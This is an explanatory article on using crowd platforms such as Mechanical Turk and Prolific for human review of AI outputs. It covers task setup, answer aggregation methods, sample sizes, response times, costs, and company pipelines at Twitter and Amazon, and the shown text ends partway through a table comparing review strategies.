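# Using microtask crowdsourcing platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific for human oversight of AI systems

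## What microtask platforms are and how they are used to check AI systems

A microtask platform is a website where an organisation can pay many people, by the job, for small pieces of online work. Each job, called a microtask, is self-contained and usually takes seconds or minutes. Examples include reading the total off a photographed receipt and saying whether two pictures show the same person. The person or organisation that posts and pays for the jobs is the requester, and the people who do them are crowd workers. Workers usually do not know why the requester wants the answers. The best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. Others still operate, including Prolific, which started in 2014 and serves both academic researchers and companies that build AI.

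Much of the work on Mechanical Turk was clerical. Of the groups of tasks that Pew Research Center found there in December 2015, 37% involved recording information from an image, often a sales receipt, and 26% involved transcribing audio or video. But companies and researchers have also used these platforms to check algorithms already in use. In this human-in-the-loop oversight, people check an AI system's outputs, and what they find can change those outputs or the system itself. By this definition, someone who draws boxes around cars to make training data for a future model is not yet overseeing an AI system.

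### One review task from start to finish

In an invented example, an online shop uses a model to keep nudity out of its product photographs. The model has let through a picture of a garden statue, and the shop wants people to judge whether that was right. This is how the shop would have asked them on Mechanical Turk.

First it wrote the question and the instructions. Amazon's *How It Works* advised requesters to say exactly how workers should answer and to include sample responses, because workers preferred tasks with clear guidance and finished them faster. Amazon's name for a single task was a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. A big job became many of these: the example in AWS's *Amazon Mechanical Turk core concepts* is a set of 10,000 images to categorise, which turns into 10,000 separate tasks that hundreds of people can work on at once. (AWS is Amazon Web Services, the division that ran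 the platform.)

On the form, which AWS's *HIT attributes* describes field by field, the shop also set the reward, the number of workers who should answer, the time each of them had, and how long the task would stay on offer. If the shop allowed 300 seconds and a worker did not finish in that time, the task went to somebody else. If nobody took the task before the offer expired, it left the marketplace unanswered. Workers chose tasks from a list, and AWS warned requesters in *The Amazon Mechanical Turk marketplace* that people would skip a task if the reward looked too low for the effort. A shop that needed every photograph checked therefore had to plan for some that no one would take.

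The shop could also limit the task to workers in a certain place, those who had passed a short test, or those with a good record on earlier tasks. It then posted the task through a web page or an API, a set of commands that lets one program give instructions to another. The API made the platform useful for oversight at scale. Gray and Suri (2019), in *Ghost Work*, a book about the people behind seemingly automated services, point out that it let developers write programs that automatically pay humans to do tasks. The shop's software could send out a doubtful photograph and collect the answers without involving an employee.

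Suppose three workers answered, and two said the statue was fine. The shop could approve or reject each submission. Approval released money the shop had paid in advance, and submissions it ignored were approved automatically after a set time. At ten cents an answer, the three judgments cost 36 cents, including the 20% fee listed in Amazon's *Pricing*. But approval was a weak check on quality. Requesters checking a model's answers often had no correct answer to compare the workers' judgments with, and workers could build up good approval records partly from requesters who never checked their work.

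Finally, the shop had to combine the three workers' answers into one, a step called aggregation. The simplest method is a majority vote. AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* explains that Ground Truth, Amazon's service for labelling datasets, consolidated the answers for the requester. Augmented AI, its service for human review of a model's outputs, did not, so the shop's own software would have had to decide whether to keep the photograph up or take it down after a two-to-one vote.

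On Prolific the steps are much the same, but the requester works with a batch of items rather than single tasks. In the version that Prolific documents for programmers, the requester uploads a file of items, attaches the instructions, and sets how many items each participant will see in one sitting. After that, the requester can no longer change the instructions. The requester then creates a study with one reward and one set of eligibility rules for everybody, publishes it, and collects the answers either individually as they come in or as a spreadsheet with the responses beside the original data. Here too, the requester can use code to approve and reject submissions, according to Prolific's *Introduction* to its API.

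### Assessing, monitoring and improving

Organisations use this kind of review for three purposes, which differ mainly in what happens to the answers.

Assessing means measuring how good a system's outputs are, which doesn't change the system until somebody acts on the results. Staff at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, wanted to know how relevant a search system's results were to sample queries. Their work log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Annotate relevance of search results for sample queries*, records that they chose Prolific's annotation tool, ran a mock-up study first, and merged each result's page title, section name and text into one field so that people would not have to scroll. They estimated that each result would take 30 seconds to judge, and that ten results and the instructions would take about six minutes. At the lowest pay and the non-profit fee in Prolific's *What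 is your pricing?*, six minutes of one person's time costs about $1.07, or roughly 11 cents a judgment.

Monitoring means checking outputs while the system is running, early enough to change what happens. Gray and Suri's example is Uber, which asked drivers for a selfie and used software to compare it with the photograph on file. When the two did not match, perhaps because the driver had shaved off a beard, Uber sent the pair to workers on CrowdFlower, a platform similar to Mechanical Turk. A worker then had a limited time to compare the faces while the passenger waited. Gray and Suri estimate that such checks occurred in one of every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day. The worker in their account, "Ayesha", is imagined. They had spent time with workers like her but never saw this task done. Uber has described the process differently. It told Privacy International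 that three reviewers look at the images and that specialist teams make the final decisions about accounts, with a majority needed to restrict a driver's access. In a story carried by the Pulitzer Center, it said that the review involves at least two people and takes less than 25 seconds. In all of these accounts, software picks out the doubtful cases and people settle them. The rule for picking out cases, here a failed face match, is the activation condition, and reviewers never see the cases it misses.

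Improving a system means feeding people's judgments back into its rules or training. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Researchers and a second automated process turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the document, and OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not name the platform that recruited the participants, so the study illustrates the method but doesn't show what any particular crowd can do. OpenAI also did not ask the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

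### Open marketplaces, vetted panels and other reviewers

Mechanical Turk was an open marketplace where new workers, once on the platform, could take tasks immediately, and requesters largely had to decide for themselves whom to trust. Prolific does more of the selection itself. *Setting standards for authentic human data collection* (Haycraft Mee, 2025), the company's own account, reports that 13% of people on the waiting list are invited to join and 55% of those invited pass the more than 110 entry checks, so about 7 in 100 people on the list get in. Prolific then repeats identity checks, audits a sample of the pool, and removes participants whose work requesters reject too often. These figures come from the company selling the service and show how much filtering it does, but a low admission rate does not establish that the people admitted give better answers.

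Prolific is what researchers call a direct panel, meaning that it recruits and vets its own participants. According to Prolific's *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes*, it does not share or rely on other companies' panels. A requester can therefore hold one company responsible for who takes part.

| | Mechanical Turk, until its closure | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Requester chose the reward for each answer | Requester chooses, but must pay at least £6 or $8 an hour |
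| Platform's fee | 20% of pay, plus another 20% on tasks with ten or more answers | 42.857% of pay for companies, 33.3% for universities and non-profits |
| Size, by the company's own figures | More than 500,000 workers | More than 300,000 participants |

Both platforms restrict the sharing of personal information. Prolific protects its participants by showing requesters an ID instead of a name and requiring permission to ask for anything that would directly identify someone. On Mechanical Turk, the restrictions covered the requester's data. AWS told customers of its labelling and review services not to share confidential, personal or health information with Mechanical Turk workers, and a task failed if the customer had not declared its data free of such material. This ruled out much of what an organisation might most want checked through these services, such as a driver's selfie.

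Crowd workers are easy to confuse with employed content moderators because they may review identical material, but their working arrangements differ. Joan, a worker in *Ghost Work*, used Mechanical Turk to judge pictures that social media users had flagged as offensive. *Locating Risk* (2025), a study of the people who design such tasks, describes a range from in-house staff at large technology companies to crowd workers on Prolific, Mechanical Turk and Remotasks. It observes that the platforms save money and time by giving workers minimal context. A crowd worker typically has a page of instructions, while an employed moderator can learn a policy over months and ask a supervisor what it means. Some arrangements fall in between. Microsoft, for example, built its own platform similar to Mechanical Turk, and outsourcing companies supplied people to work on it.

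Marketplaces for specialists, such as Mercor, are at the other end of the range. Their customers want experts to write, rate or correct material in their own field. These firms select the people they offer, whereas Mechanical Turk sold access to whoever was available. Prolific has moved partly in this direction. For an extra charge, it offers participants with tested skills in fact-checking or red-teaming (trying to provoke a system into bad behaviour), and people with confirmed qualifications in healthcare or the sciences. Results from this group are weak evidence about Prolific's ordinary participants, and vice versa.

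### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon named Mechanical Turk after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside it. The company first built the platform to help label data for its own shop (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*). In 2018, it began encouraging people to label and review data for SageMaker, its machine-learning service, according to *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (Wheatley, 2026).

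The service closed in two steps. From 30 July 2026, Amazon accepted no new customers, and it told existing users that the change would not affect them. AWS calls this stage "maintenance", meaning that it keeps a service running but adds nothing to it. The date was public by 30 June, when Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud consultancy, included it in a list. The list gives the same date for several other SageMaker tools, including Model Monitor, which tracks models in use. This suggests that AWS was cutting back its range of services more widely, at least at this stage.

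Despite its earlier reassurance to existing users, Amazon announced in late August that it would shut the platform permanently on 30 September, and it did. Augmented AI and Ground Truth lost access to Mechanical Turk workers that day. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) gave requesters until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, after which approval was automatic. The company set 30 November as the date for refunding prepaid balances and will keep transaction histories available until 28 January 2027.

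Amazon said only that it had made the decision "following an assessment". Krista Pawloski, a data worker and an organiser with the workers' advocacy group Turkopticon, told CNBC that the platform had been in decline for years, as Amazon invested less in it and many workers moved to competitors. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) puts more weight on changes in the market, where AI now handles more of the basic tasks and specialised companies increasingly package the human work that is still worth paying for. The two explanations are plausible and compatible, but neither comes with usage figures. As The Next Web noted, Amazon did not say how many workers were still active, and the figure of 500,000 came from Amazon's own documentation, not a recent count.

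*Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio, 2025) examined all 250 articles published between 2013 and 2024 at the main conference on crowdsourcing. It found a gradual shift, visible from 2018, from studying how to get good labels from workers to studying how people and AI systems make decisions together, including when people trust a system too much. Much of the research on crowds as labellers is therefore older than the research on crowds as overseers, and a good part of the labelling research comes from a platform that no longer exists.

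Different kinds of evidence address different questions about crowd oversight. Calculations can establish how many reviewers a given flow of outputs requires and how long their answers will take, if the assumptions hold. Company reports are firms' own accounts of what they have built. Audits show what outsiders can find out about a system with recruited participants, and experiments measure how often people catch errors under controlled conditions. Measurements on the platform itself are needed to determine whether answers are careful, or even come from humans. Surveys cover what the work pays, what harm it does and how much say workers have in it.

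## Calculating how many reviewers, how large a sample and how long a wait

Two of the three workers approved the photograph of the garden statue, but the shop did not know how reliable that answer was. A requester can partly work out the reliability in advance, along with how many outputs to check, how long the answers will take and what they will cost.

### Combining several answers

The simplest case has two possible answers and an odd number of workers, who are all equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If each worker is right with probability p, the chance that the majority of n workers is right is the sum, over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

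C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k workers out of n. Suppose each worker is right 70% of the time. All three of three workers are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Five workers raise this to 83.7%, seven to 87.4% and eleven to 92.2%. Each extra pair of workers costs the same and adds less. Voting also works in reverse: if each worker is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

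The assumption that workers err independently is doubtful, because they all see the same picture and instructions, and some items mislead most of them. Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items but only 30% of the time on the rest. Average accuracy is still 70%, so a requester who measured only that would not notice the problem. But three votes now give 76.0% and five give 78.6%. Adding more voters makes the crowd nearly certain to get the ordinary items right and the misleading ones wrong, so accuracy peaks at 80.7% with 13 votes and then falls towards 80%. For the misleading items, the shop would do better to add a line about statues to its instructions than to buy more votes.

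High agreement among workers does not rule this problem out. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a project to mark names in text where annotators tended to miss the same hard names, so they agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

How many workers it takes to match an expert depends on the question. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers redo parts of five language-labelling jobs that experts had already done, with ten workers on each item. In one job, workers rated 100 headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. On average, the combined ratings of four workers agreed with the experts as well as a single expert did. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took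 nine, and for fear even ten fell short of one expert.

In another job, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another. The majority vote of ten workers was right 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% of the items in one part of the dataset and 96% in another. Workers did best at deciding which kind of president a passage referred to. Their majority vote differed from the experts' label on only one of 177 items, and on that item the expert label was wrong and nine of the ten workers were right.

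These were short questions with a fixed set of answers or a numerical scale. The results support using several non-experts in place of an expert for such questions, but a requester with a different kind of question has to measure how many non-experts are needed. The prices are also out of date. Snow and colleagues collected 21,690 answers for $25.82. At Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour, that sum would buy about half a second of work per answer, before Prolific's fee.

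### Estimating how often each worker is wrong

A majority vote counts a careless worker's answer as heavily as a careful one's. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates even when nobody knows the correct answers. They were concerned with errors in patient records, but the method suits crowds because it needs only a table of who gave which answer to which item. For photographs that are either "bad" or "fine", it runs like this:

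1. Estimate the answers. A majority vote can supply the starting estimate for each photograph.
2. Treat those estimates as provisionally true, and work out two error rates for each worker: how often the worker passes bad photographs and how often the worker flags fine ones. Also estimate how common bad photographs are.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each photograph is bad, giving more weight to the answers of workers who seem reliable.
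4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example that translates directly into reviewing photographs. Suppose 20% of photographs are bad. Worker A flags 75% of bad photographs but also 40% of fine ones. Worker B flags 65% of the bad and 30% of the fine, and worker C flags 90% of the bad and 20% of the fine. A and B flag a photograph and C passes it. To weigh the two possibilities, multiply how common each kind of photograph is by the chance that each worker would respond to it in that way:

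- Bad: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- Fine: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The photograph has only an 11% chance of being bad, although two of the three workers flagged it. Fine photographs are common, A and B often flag them by mistake, and C, who didn't flag this one, rarely misses a bad one.

The method also discounts workers who answer without looking. Someone who flags 90% of bad photographs and 90% of fine ones provides no information, so the calculation gives their answers no weight. A worker who is nearly always wrong is more useful, because a requester who notices can reverse the answers. *Trustworthy Human Computation*, a survey of the field (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022), mentions workers who ticked "junk mail" when told to tick normal mail.

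How much Dawid-Skene improves on majority voting depends on the kind of errors workers make. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the two methods on simulated workers, with three labels for each item. When the crowd had five experts and seven mediocre workers, majority voting recovered 85.4% of the correct labels and Dawid-Skene 88.7%. When the crowd included two adversarial workers and errors depended on the correct answer, the figures were 79.4% and 88.1%. Dawid-Skene does better with the second crowd because it estimates a separate error rate for each kind of item, which majority voting cannot do. However, simulated workers are a favourable test, because real workers may share mistakes in ways that neither method allows for.

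Dawid-Skene does not solve the problem of the misleading fifth, because it assumes that, given the correct answer, workers make mistakes independently of one another. If most workers take the statue for a nude person, the method will probably accept their answer and rate the few who saw a statue as less accurate. Kashima and colleagues list later methods that model how hard each task is or how workers' answers are correlated. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* reports another weakness: the standard procedure often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1. A worker with an estimated error rate of 0 would outvote everyone else. Adding a small amount to every count before calculating the rates avoids this.

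Gold questions, tasks with known answers mixed in among the real ones, provide outside evidence of workers' accuracy. The requester can use them to exclude careless workers, to measure error rates directly, or to give Dawid-Skene better starting values than a majority vote would. *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes a system for combining labels from several sources that includes this last option.

Snow and colleagues used expert-labelled examples as gold questions and weighted each worker's votes by their record on them. In the simplest version, a worker with accuracy a receives the weight log(a/(1 − a)). A worker who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20 and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 90% worker outvotes two 70% workers. A worker who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Their fuller version, which uses separate error rates for each answer, raised accuracy by an average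 of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on a task about the order of events.

If one task in ten is a gold question, the requester pays for ten answers to get nine new ones. Gold questions also give only a rough estimate of a worker's accuracy. A worker who gets 80 of 100 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 72% to 88%, and with 20 questions the range is more than twice as wide. Gold questions reveal only the mistakes they test for. If the shop's gold set contains no statues, workers can score perfectly on it and still misjudge every statue.

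The probabilities from any of these methods need checking before anyone relies on them. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) found that majority voting tends to be underconfident and Dawid-Skene overconfident. It measured expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between a method's confidence and how often it is right. On a set of human answers, the error was 16.9% for majority voting and 6.8% for Dawid-Skene. On answers from a group of language models, majority voting had the lower error, at 1.5% compared with 8.9% for Dawid-Skene. A shop that wants to remove photographs automatically at 95% probability should first use gold questions to find out how often answers it rates at 95% are right.

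### When bad outputs are rare

An AI system already in use may fail only rarely, in which case even accurate reviewers raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad, and reviewers are 90% accurate on both good and bad outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, one reviewer would flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and 990 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 90 of those 1,080 flags, about 8%, would be correct.

Adding reviewers helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent, which is the assumption behind the table. The last row shows a cheaper arrangement, in which one person reviews everything and four others review only what that person flagged.

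| Rule for flagging an output | Bad outputs flagged, of 100 | Good outputs flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 990 | 8% | 10,000 |
| At least two of three | 97 | 277 | 26% | 30,000 |
| At least three of five | 99 | 85 | 54% | 50,000 |
| At least four of five | 92 | 5 | 95% | 50,000 |
| All five | 59 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% | 50,000 |
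| One reviewer, then four more on flagged outputs; at least three of five | 90 | 52 | 63% | 14,320 |

If three of five reviewers must vote to flag an output, about 54% of flags are right. Requiring a fourth vote raises this to 95% but misses seven more bad outputs. A bare majority therefore suits a requester that cares most about missed failures, while one that will punish somebody based on a flag should require more votes. The two-stage arrangement needs less than a third of the reviews but misses every bad output that the first reviewer passes.

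Mistakes that reviewers share are especially harmful here because there are so many good outputs. Suppose 1% of the good outputs, 99 in all, look bad to every reviewer, as the statue might. The share of flags that are correct then falls from 54% to 35% under the three-of-five rule and from 95% to 47% under the four-of-five rule. No voting rule can remove those 99, so someone who knows the policy better has to check what the crowd flags.

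### How many outputs to check

A requester that only wants to know how often a system fails can check a random sample. Suppose reviewers check 300 outputs and find no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the requester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other samples with no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked, so showing that fewer than one output in 1,000 fails takes about 3,000 checks. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

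The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of outputs. A random sample of 300 with no errors gives about the same bound on the error rate for 10,000 outputs as for ten million. But the sample has to be random. If software selects only outputs in which the model had low confidence, the bound applies to those outputs and not to errors the model makes confidently. The bound also applies only to the version of the system that produced the sample, so an update requires a new sample.

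The rule assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they miss one failure in ten, the bound loosens only slightly, from 1% to 1.1%. False alarms are a bigger problem. Reviewers who wrongly flag 10% of good outputs will raise about 30 flags in 300 checks even if the system never fails, so a sample with no flags will almost never occur. An expert could recheck those 30 outputs.

The requester could instead correct the total. In the earlier example, a single reviewer flags 10.8% of outputs when only 1% are bad. The reviewer flags 90% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones, so subtracting 10% from 10.8% and dividing by 0.8 (90% minus 10%) gives the correct figure of 1%. The same correction works for a model judge, a language model used to rate outputs. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate is actually 9.5%, the same flags imply that 1.6% of outputs are bad. Measuring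 a false-alarm rate of 10% to within half a percentage point would take about 14,000 gold questions. For rare failures, individual crowd reviewers are therefore better at finding outputs for an expert to examine than at measuring how common the failures are.

### How long the answers take

*Tuning Crowdsourced Human Computation* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2016) divides the wait for an answer into the time until a worker accepts the task and the time the worker takes to do it. In its model, higher pay shortens only the first. A requester with a deadline can therefore start with a low reward and raise it if too few workers accept. In *Finish Them!*, Gao and Parameswaran (2014) found that adjusting the reward over time cut costs by up to 30% compared with an earlier method that fixed the price at the start.

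Asking several people makes the wait longer, because the requester has to wait for the slowest. If answer times average one minute and follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption for waiting times, five workers who start together will all have answered after 2.3 minutes on average. The third answer arrives after about 47 seconds on average, and if the first three agree, they settle a majority vote of five.

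A requester can get answers faster by recruiting workers before it needs them. For *VizWiz*, Bigham, Jayant and colleagues (2010) built a phone application that let blind people photograph something, ask a question aloud and hear answers from Mechanical Turk workers. The software began looking for workers as soon as the user started taking the picture. It posted far more tasks than it needed and gave arriving workers old questions to answer until a new one came in.

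Eleven users asked 82 questions, and the first answer took 133 seconds on average. That answer was correct for 71 of the questions (86.6%), if an accurate explanation of why the photograph was unusable counts as correct. Every user had received a correct answer by the third one. In a second trial, the researchers kept a standing pool of workers at a cost of $4.67 an hour, and the average time to a correct answer fell to 27 seconds. This trial had only three users and 15 questions, and it also added a warning about dark or blurred pictures, so the pool may not account for the whole improvement.

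Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011), in *Crowds in Two Seconds*, paid workers to wait instead of giving them old questions. Workers accepted a task, left its page open and did other jobs until a sound and a pop-up message alerted them. The experiment varied the maximum wait from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. When it was two minutes, half of the workers responded within 1.9 seconds and 83% eventually did the task. When it was 30 minutes, the median response took 10.3 seconds and 49% did the task.

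A small bonus made up for much of the delay. With waits of up to ten minutes, 25% of workers responded within two seconds. When the researchers offered three cents for responding that quickly, 61% did. In a separate test with eight workers waiting, the system collected five opinions on a choice between two pictures in as little as five seconds. That is fast enough for a decision somebody is waiting on, but faster responses don't shorten the review itself, which may take 30 seconds.

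How many people should be waiting depends on how often tasks arrive. Bernstein, Karger and Miller (2012), in *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, treated the problem like that of a telephone exchange with a limited number of lines. Each task takes one worker out of the pool, and the system starts recruiting a replacement. If tasks arrive in a burst, they can empty the pool before the replacements come. The load, ρ, is the average number of tasks that arrive in the time it takes to recruit one replacement. If a full pool has c workers, the Erlang loss formula gives the proportion of the time that it is empty:

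(ρ^c / c!) ÷ (1 + ρ + ρ^2/2! + … + ρ^c/c!)

If a task arrives every 30 seconds on average and recruiting a replacement worker takes a minute, the load is 2. With three workers on call, the formula gives 1.33 ÷ 6.33, so all of them are in use 21% of the time. This falls to 3.7% with five on call and 0.3% with seven. A task that arrives when all the workers are in use waits about a minute for a new recruit, so the average delay across all tasks is about 13 seconds with three workers on call and 2 seconds with five.

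The formula holds however much recruitment times vary. The standard result does require tasks to arrive independently of one another and at a steady average rate, although Bernstein and colleagues say the pattern of arrivals does not matter. An AI system that suddenly starts failing will send its doubtful cases in a burst, and a requester that wants five opinions on each case effectively receives five tasks at once. In both situations the pool will be empty more often than the formula predicts.

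In the earlier experiments, about 10–20% of waiting workers did not respond at all, so a pool of five that is empty only 3.7% of the time could still fail to answer promptly in nearly a fifth of cases. Adding workers does not fix this unless the system calls a second person when the first does not respond.

Sharing a pool of workers helps more than enlarging it. Two requesters who each have a load of 2 and five workers will each find nobody available 3.7% of the time. If they combine their workers into one pool of ten, the figure drops to 0.5%. A platform can organise this more easily than a single requester can.

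Bernstein and colleagues also tried calling workers back before the task was ready. In a game where 50 workers had to click on a cartoon mole, they took a median of half a second to start moving the mouse towards it with the early call, compared with 1.36 seconds when the call and the mole came at the same time. The game measures how quickly people react to something they are watching for, and judging whether an output is acceptable takes longer.

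### What a review costs

Suppose a company wants five people to review each of 1,000 outputs and each review takes 30 seconds. That is 5,000 reviews and 41.7 hours of work. At Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour, the reviewers earn $333.33. Prolific charges the company a fee of 42.857%, or $142.86, which brings the total to $476.19, about 48 cents an output. A university or non-profit would pay $444.44 in total. Some customers also owe value-added tax on the fee.

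The real bill is likely to be higher. Prolific calculates hourly pay from the median time participants take, not from the requester's estimate. If reviews take 45 seconds instead of 30, the company's minimum bill rises from $476 to $714. Even at 30 seconds per review, it rises to $524 if each person spends a minute reading the instructions before reviewing 20 outputs. If the company has to discard careless answers, the cost per usable answer rises further.

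Paying the minimum may also change who answers. Prolific recommends at least $12 an hour, which would bring the original job to $714. It also cites research by Aksoy and Nevo (2025) that suggests about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes. Prolific explains that lower pay attracts a narrower group of people. It earns a percentage of what requesters pay, so it benefits from higher rates, but the concern is reasonable for a review that needs answers from different kinds of people.

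Minimum pay has changed the cost of waiting even more. Bernstein and colleagues paid half a cent a minute, or 30 cents an hour, to keep one worker on call. Time spent waiting inside a Prolific study would presumably count towards the hourly minimum, so each waiting person would cost a company $11.43 an hour, including the fee. In the example with a load of 2 and a full pool of five, about three people are waiting at any moment. Keeping them waiting would have cost 92 cents an hour at the 2011 rate and would cost about $35 an hour on Prolific, not counting pay for reviewing.

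Reviewing fewer outputs saves more than paying people less. Five reviews of each output in a random sample of 300 would cost the company $143 at minimum pay. The two-stage arrangement, in which four more people see only what the first person flagged, would cover all 1,000 outputs for about $136 if 1% of them were bad and reviewers were 90% accurate. Giving every output five reviews becomes impractical as volume grows. A service that produces a million outputs a day would need nearly 42,000 hours of reviewing, at a cost of about $476,000, every day.

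## Company accounts of sending live decisions to crowd workers

Because of such costs, a company that brings crowd workers into a large live system has to decide which cases the workers will see. Twitter sent them search terms that had suddenly become popular. Amazon Augmented AI let customers send for review the outputs a model was unsure of, a random sample, or both. Most of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from the companies that built or sold them.

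### Twitter's search spikes

During the 2012 US presidential debates, people suddenly began searching Twitter for #bindersfullofwomen, after a remark by the candidate Mitt Romney. Twitter's models had never seen the phrase and had no way of knowing that it referred to politics and not office supplies. Within a few hours the searches would be over. In January 2013 two Twitter employees, Chen and Jain, in *Improving Twitter Search with Real-Time Human Computation*, described how the company got help from people in time:

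1. Twitter logged every search, and software kept a running count for each term. To decide whether a term was currently popular, the software used statistics such as a count that gave more weight to recent searches, where the searches came from, and when a person had last judged the term.
2. When a term became popular enough, the software posted it to Mechanical Turk and kept checking for a response.
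3. A worker answered several questions about it, such as which category it belonged to, whether it referred to a person, and if so, who.
4. As soon as one worker had answered, the software passed the information to Twitter's search and advertising systems, which used it the next time somebody searched for the term.

Chen and Jain give the example of "Big Bird", a *Sesame Street* character who came up in a debate. Once a worker had categorised the term as politics, Twitter could show people searching for it advertisements from the Obama or Romney campaigns instead of ones for a children's programme. The software also sent old terms back to be judged again, because their meaning could change. People who searched for Clint Eastwood usually wanted his films, but during the Republican convention they may have wanted political tweets.

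The system sent search terms to workers based on popularity, not on the models' uncertainty. A term that few people searched for never reached a worker, however wrong the models' interpretation was. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, since a mistake about a popular term affects more people. But it was only partly oversight, because the workers were supplying a missing fact rather than checking an answer the system had already given.

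The same workers did check the system's results in other tasks. Chen and Jain write that Twitter often ran experiments to measure search quality and ad relevance, and that it used one small pool of judges for all such work. A Twitter spokesperson also told Talking Points Memo, for *Inside Twitter's Human Search Army*, that the company had for some time used people to measure how well its search algorithms performed. Twitter did not explain how the judges scored the results or what the scores were.

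Twitter picked the pool by hand after trying the alternatives. In-house judges did good work but mostly kept fixed hours, and it was hard to hire more of them quickly. Amazon's standard filters and CrowdFlower could supply plenty of people, but careless workers kept getting through, and the workforce changed too often to train. Gold questions and statistical checks on workers took time and money to prepare and did not suit the open-ended research questions Twitter often asked. Workers in its own pool lived in different places and between them worked at almost all hours. They already knew the questions, could ask for help in forums and chat rooms, and told Twitter when a list of categories lacked a useful one.

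Because Twitter trusted these workers, it could act on one answer instead of waiting for several. A single worker who is right 90% of the time is about as accurate as the majority of three independent workers who are each right 80% of the time (89.6%), and the answer comes sooner. But with no second answer to compare it with, a mistake goes straight into the live system. A second opinion from this pool might not have helped much either, because the judges often used the chat rooms to work out answers together. This may well have improved their answers, but it also made them more likely to share mistakes.

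Chen and Jain give no error rates, response times or figures from their trials of the alternatives. Twitter declined to tell Talking Points Memo how many workers it used, how it evaluated them or what it paid. It had also only recently launched the system. The account is good evidence that such a pipeline could run, but it does not show whether the hand-picked pool was more accurate than a filtered crowd, or by how much.

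### Amazon Augmented AI

Augmented AI, which AWS made generally available in 2020, offered a similar pipeline ready-made. It had built-in connections to AWS's own models Rekognition, which can label unsafe images, and Textract, which reads forms. According to AWS's *Create a Human Review Workflow*, a customer set it up by choosing when items would go to human review, who would review them, what instructions reviewers would get, how many people should see each item and where to store the results.

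If the online shop with the garden statue had used Amazon Augmented AI, Rekognition would have given each photograph labels such as "Graphic Male Nudity", each with a confidence score out of 100. Augmented AI would then have checked the labels against the shop's conditions and, if any condition was met, created a review task with the photograph and the labels in question. It would have stored the workers' answers with the model's original output and the results of the condition checks. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* suggests that customers can also use the stored answers to retrain a model.

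According to AWS, the stored record for image moderation contains only positive answers, so it omits a worker's "No content" response. A shop that wanted to know how often Rekognition had raised a false alarm would have had to work it out from the missing answers.

The built-in conditions for triggering human review work only with Rekognition and Textract. A customer using any other model has to write code that decides when to request a review, and every request leads to a review. If a customer connects Rekognition or Textract without setting any conditions, every output goes to a person.

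At the launch, AWS named the UK's National Health Service, T-Mobile and Deloitte among the customers and partners using Augmented AI. They could choose employees or outside contractors as reviewers instead of crowd workers, so the list does not show that any of them used a crowd. The documentation reliably describes what the software can do, but it does not give reviewers' error rates or compare the final decisions with those the models would have made alone.

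### Low confidence and random samples

A confidence condition sends an output to people when its confidence score falls in a chosen range. In a payslip example from AWS's *JSON Schema for Human Loop Activation Conditions in Amazon Augmented AI*, people review the employee's name if Textract's confidence is below 60 for the whole field and below 85 for each word. A sampling condition sends people a fixed percentage of outputs, from 0.01% to 100%, whatever their scores.

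Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 photographs one verdict and one confidence score. It scores 1,000 verdicts below 90, and 200 of these are wrong. It scores the other 9,000 at 90 or above, and 90 of these are wrong. If reviewers never make mistakes, they will on average find the following:

| Which verdicts people review | Reviews | Low-confidence errors found, of 200 | High-confidence errors found, of 90 |
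|---|---|---|---|
| All those below 90 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| A random 10% of everything | 1,000 | 20 | 9 |
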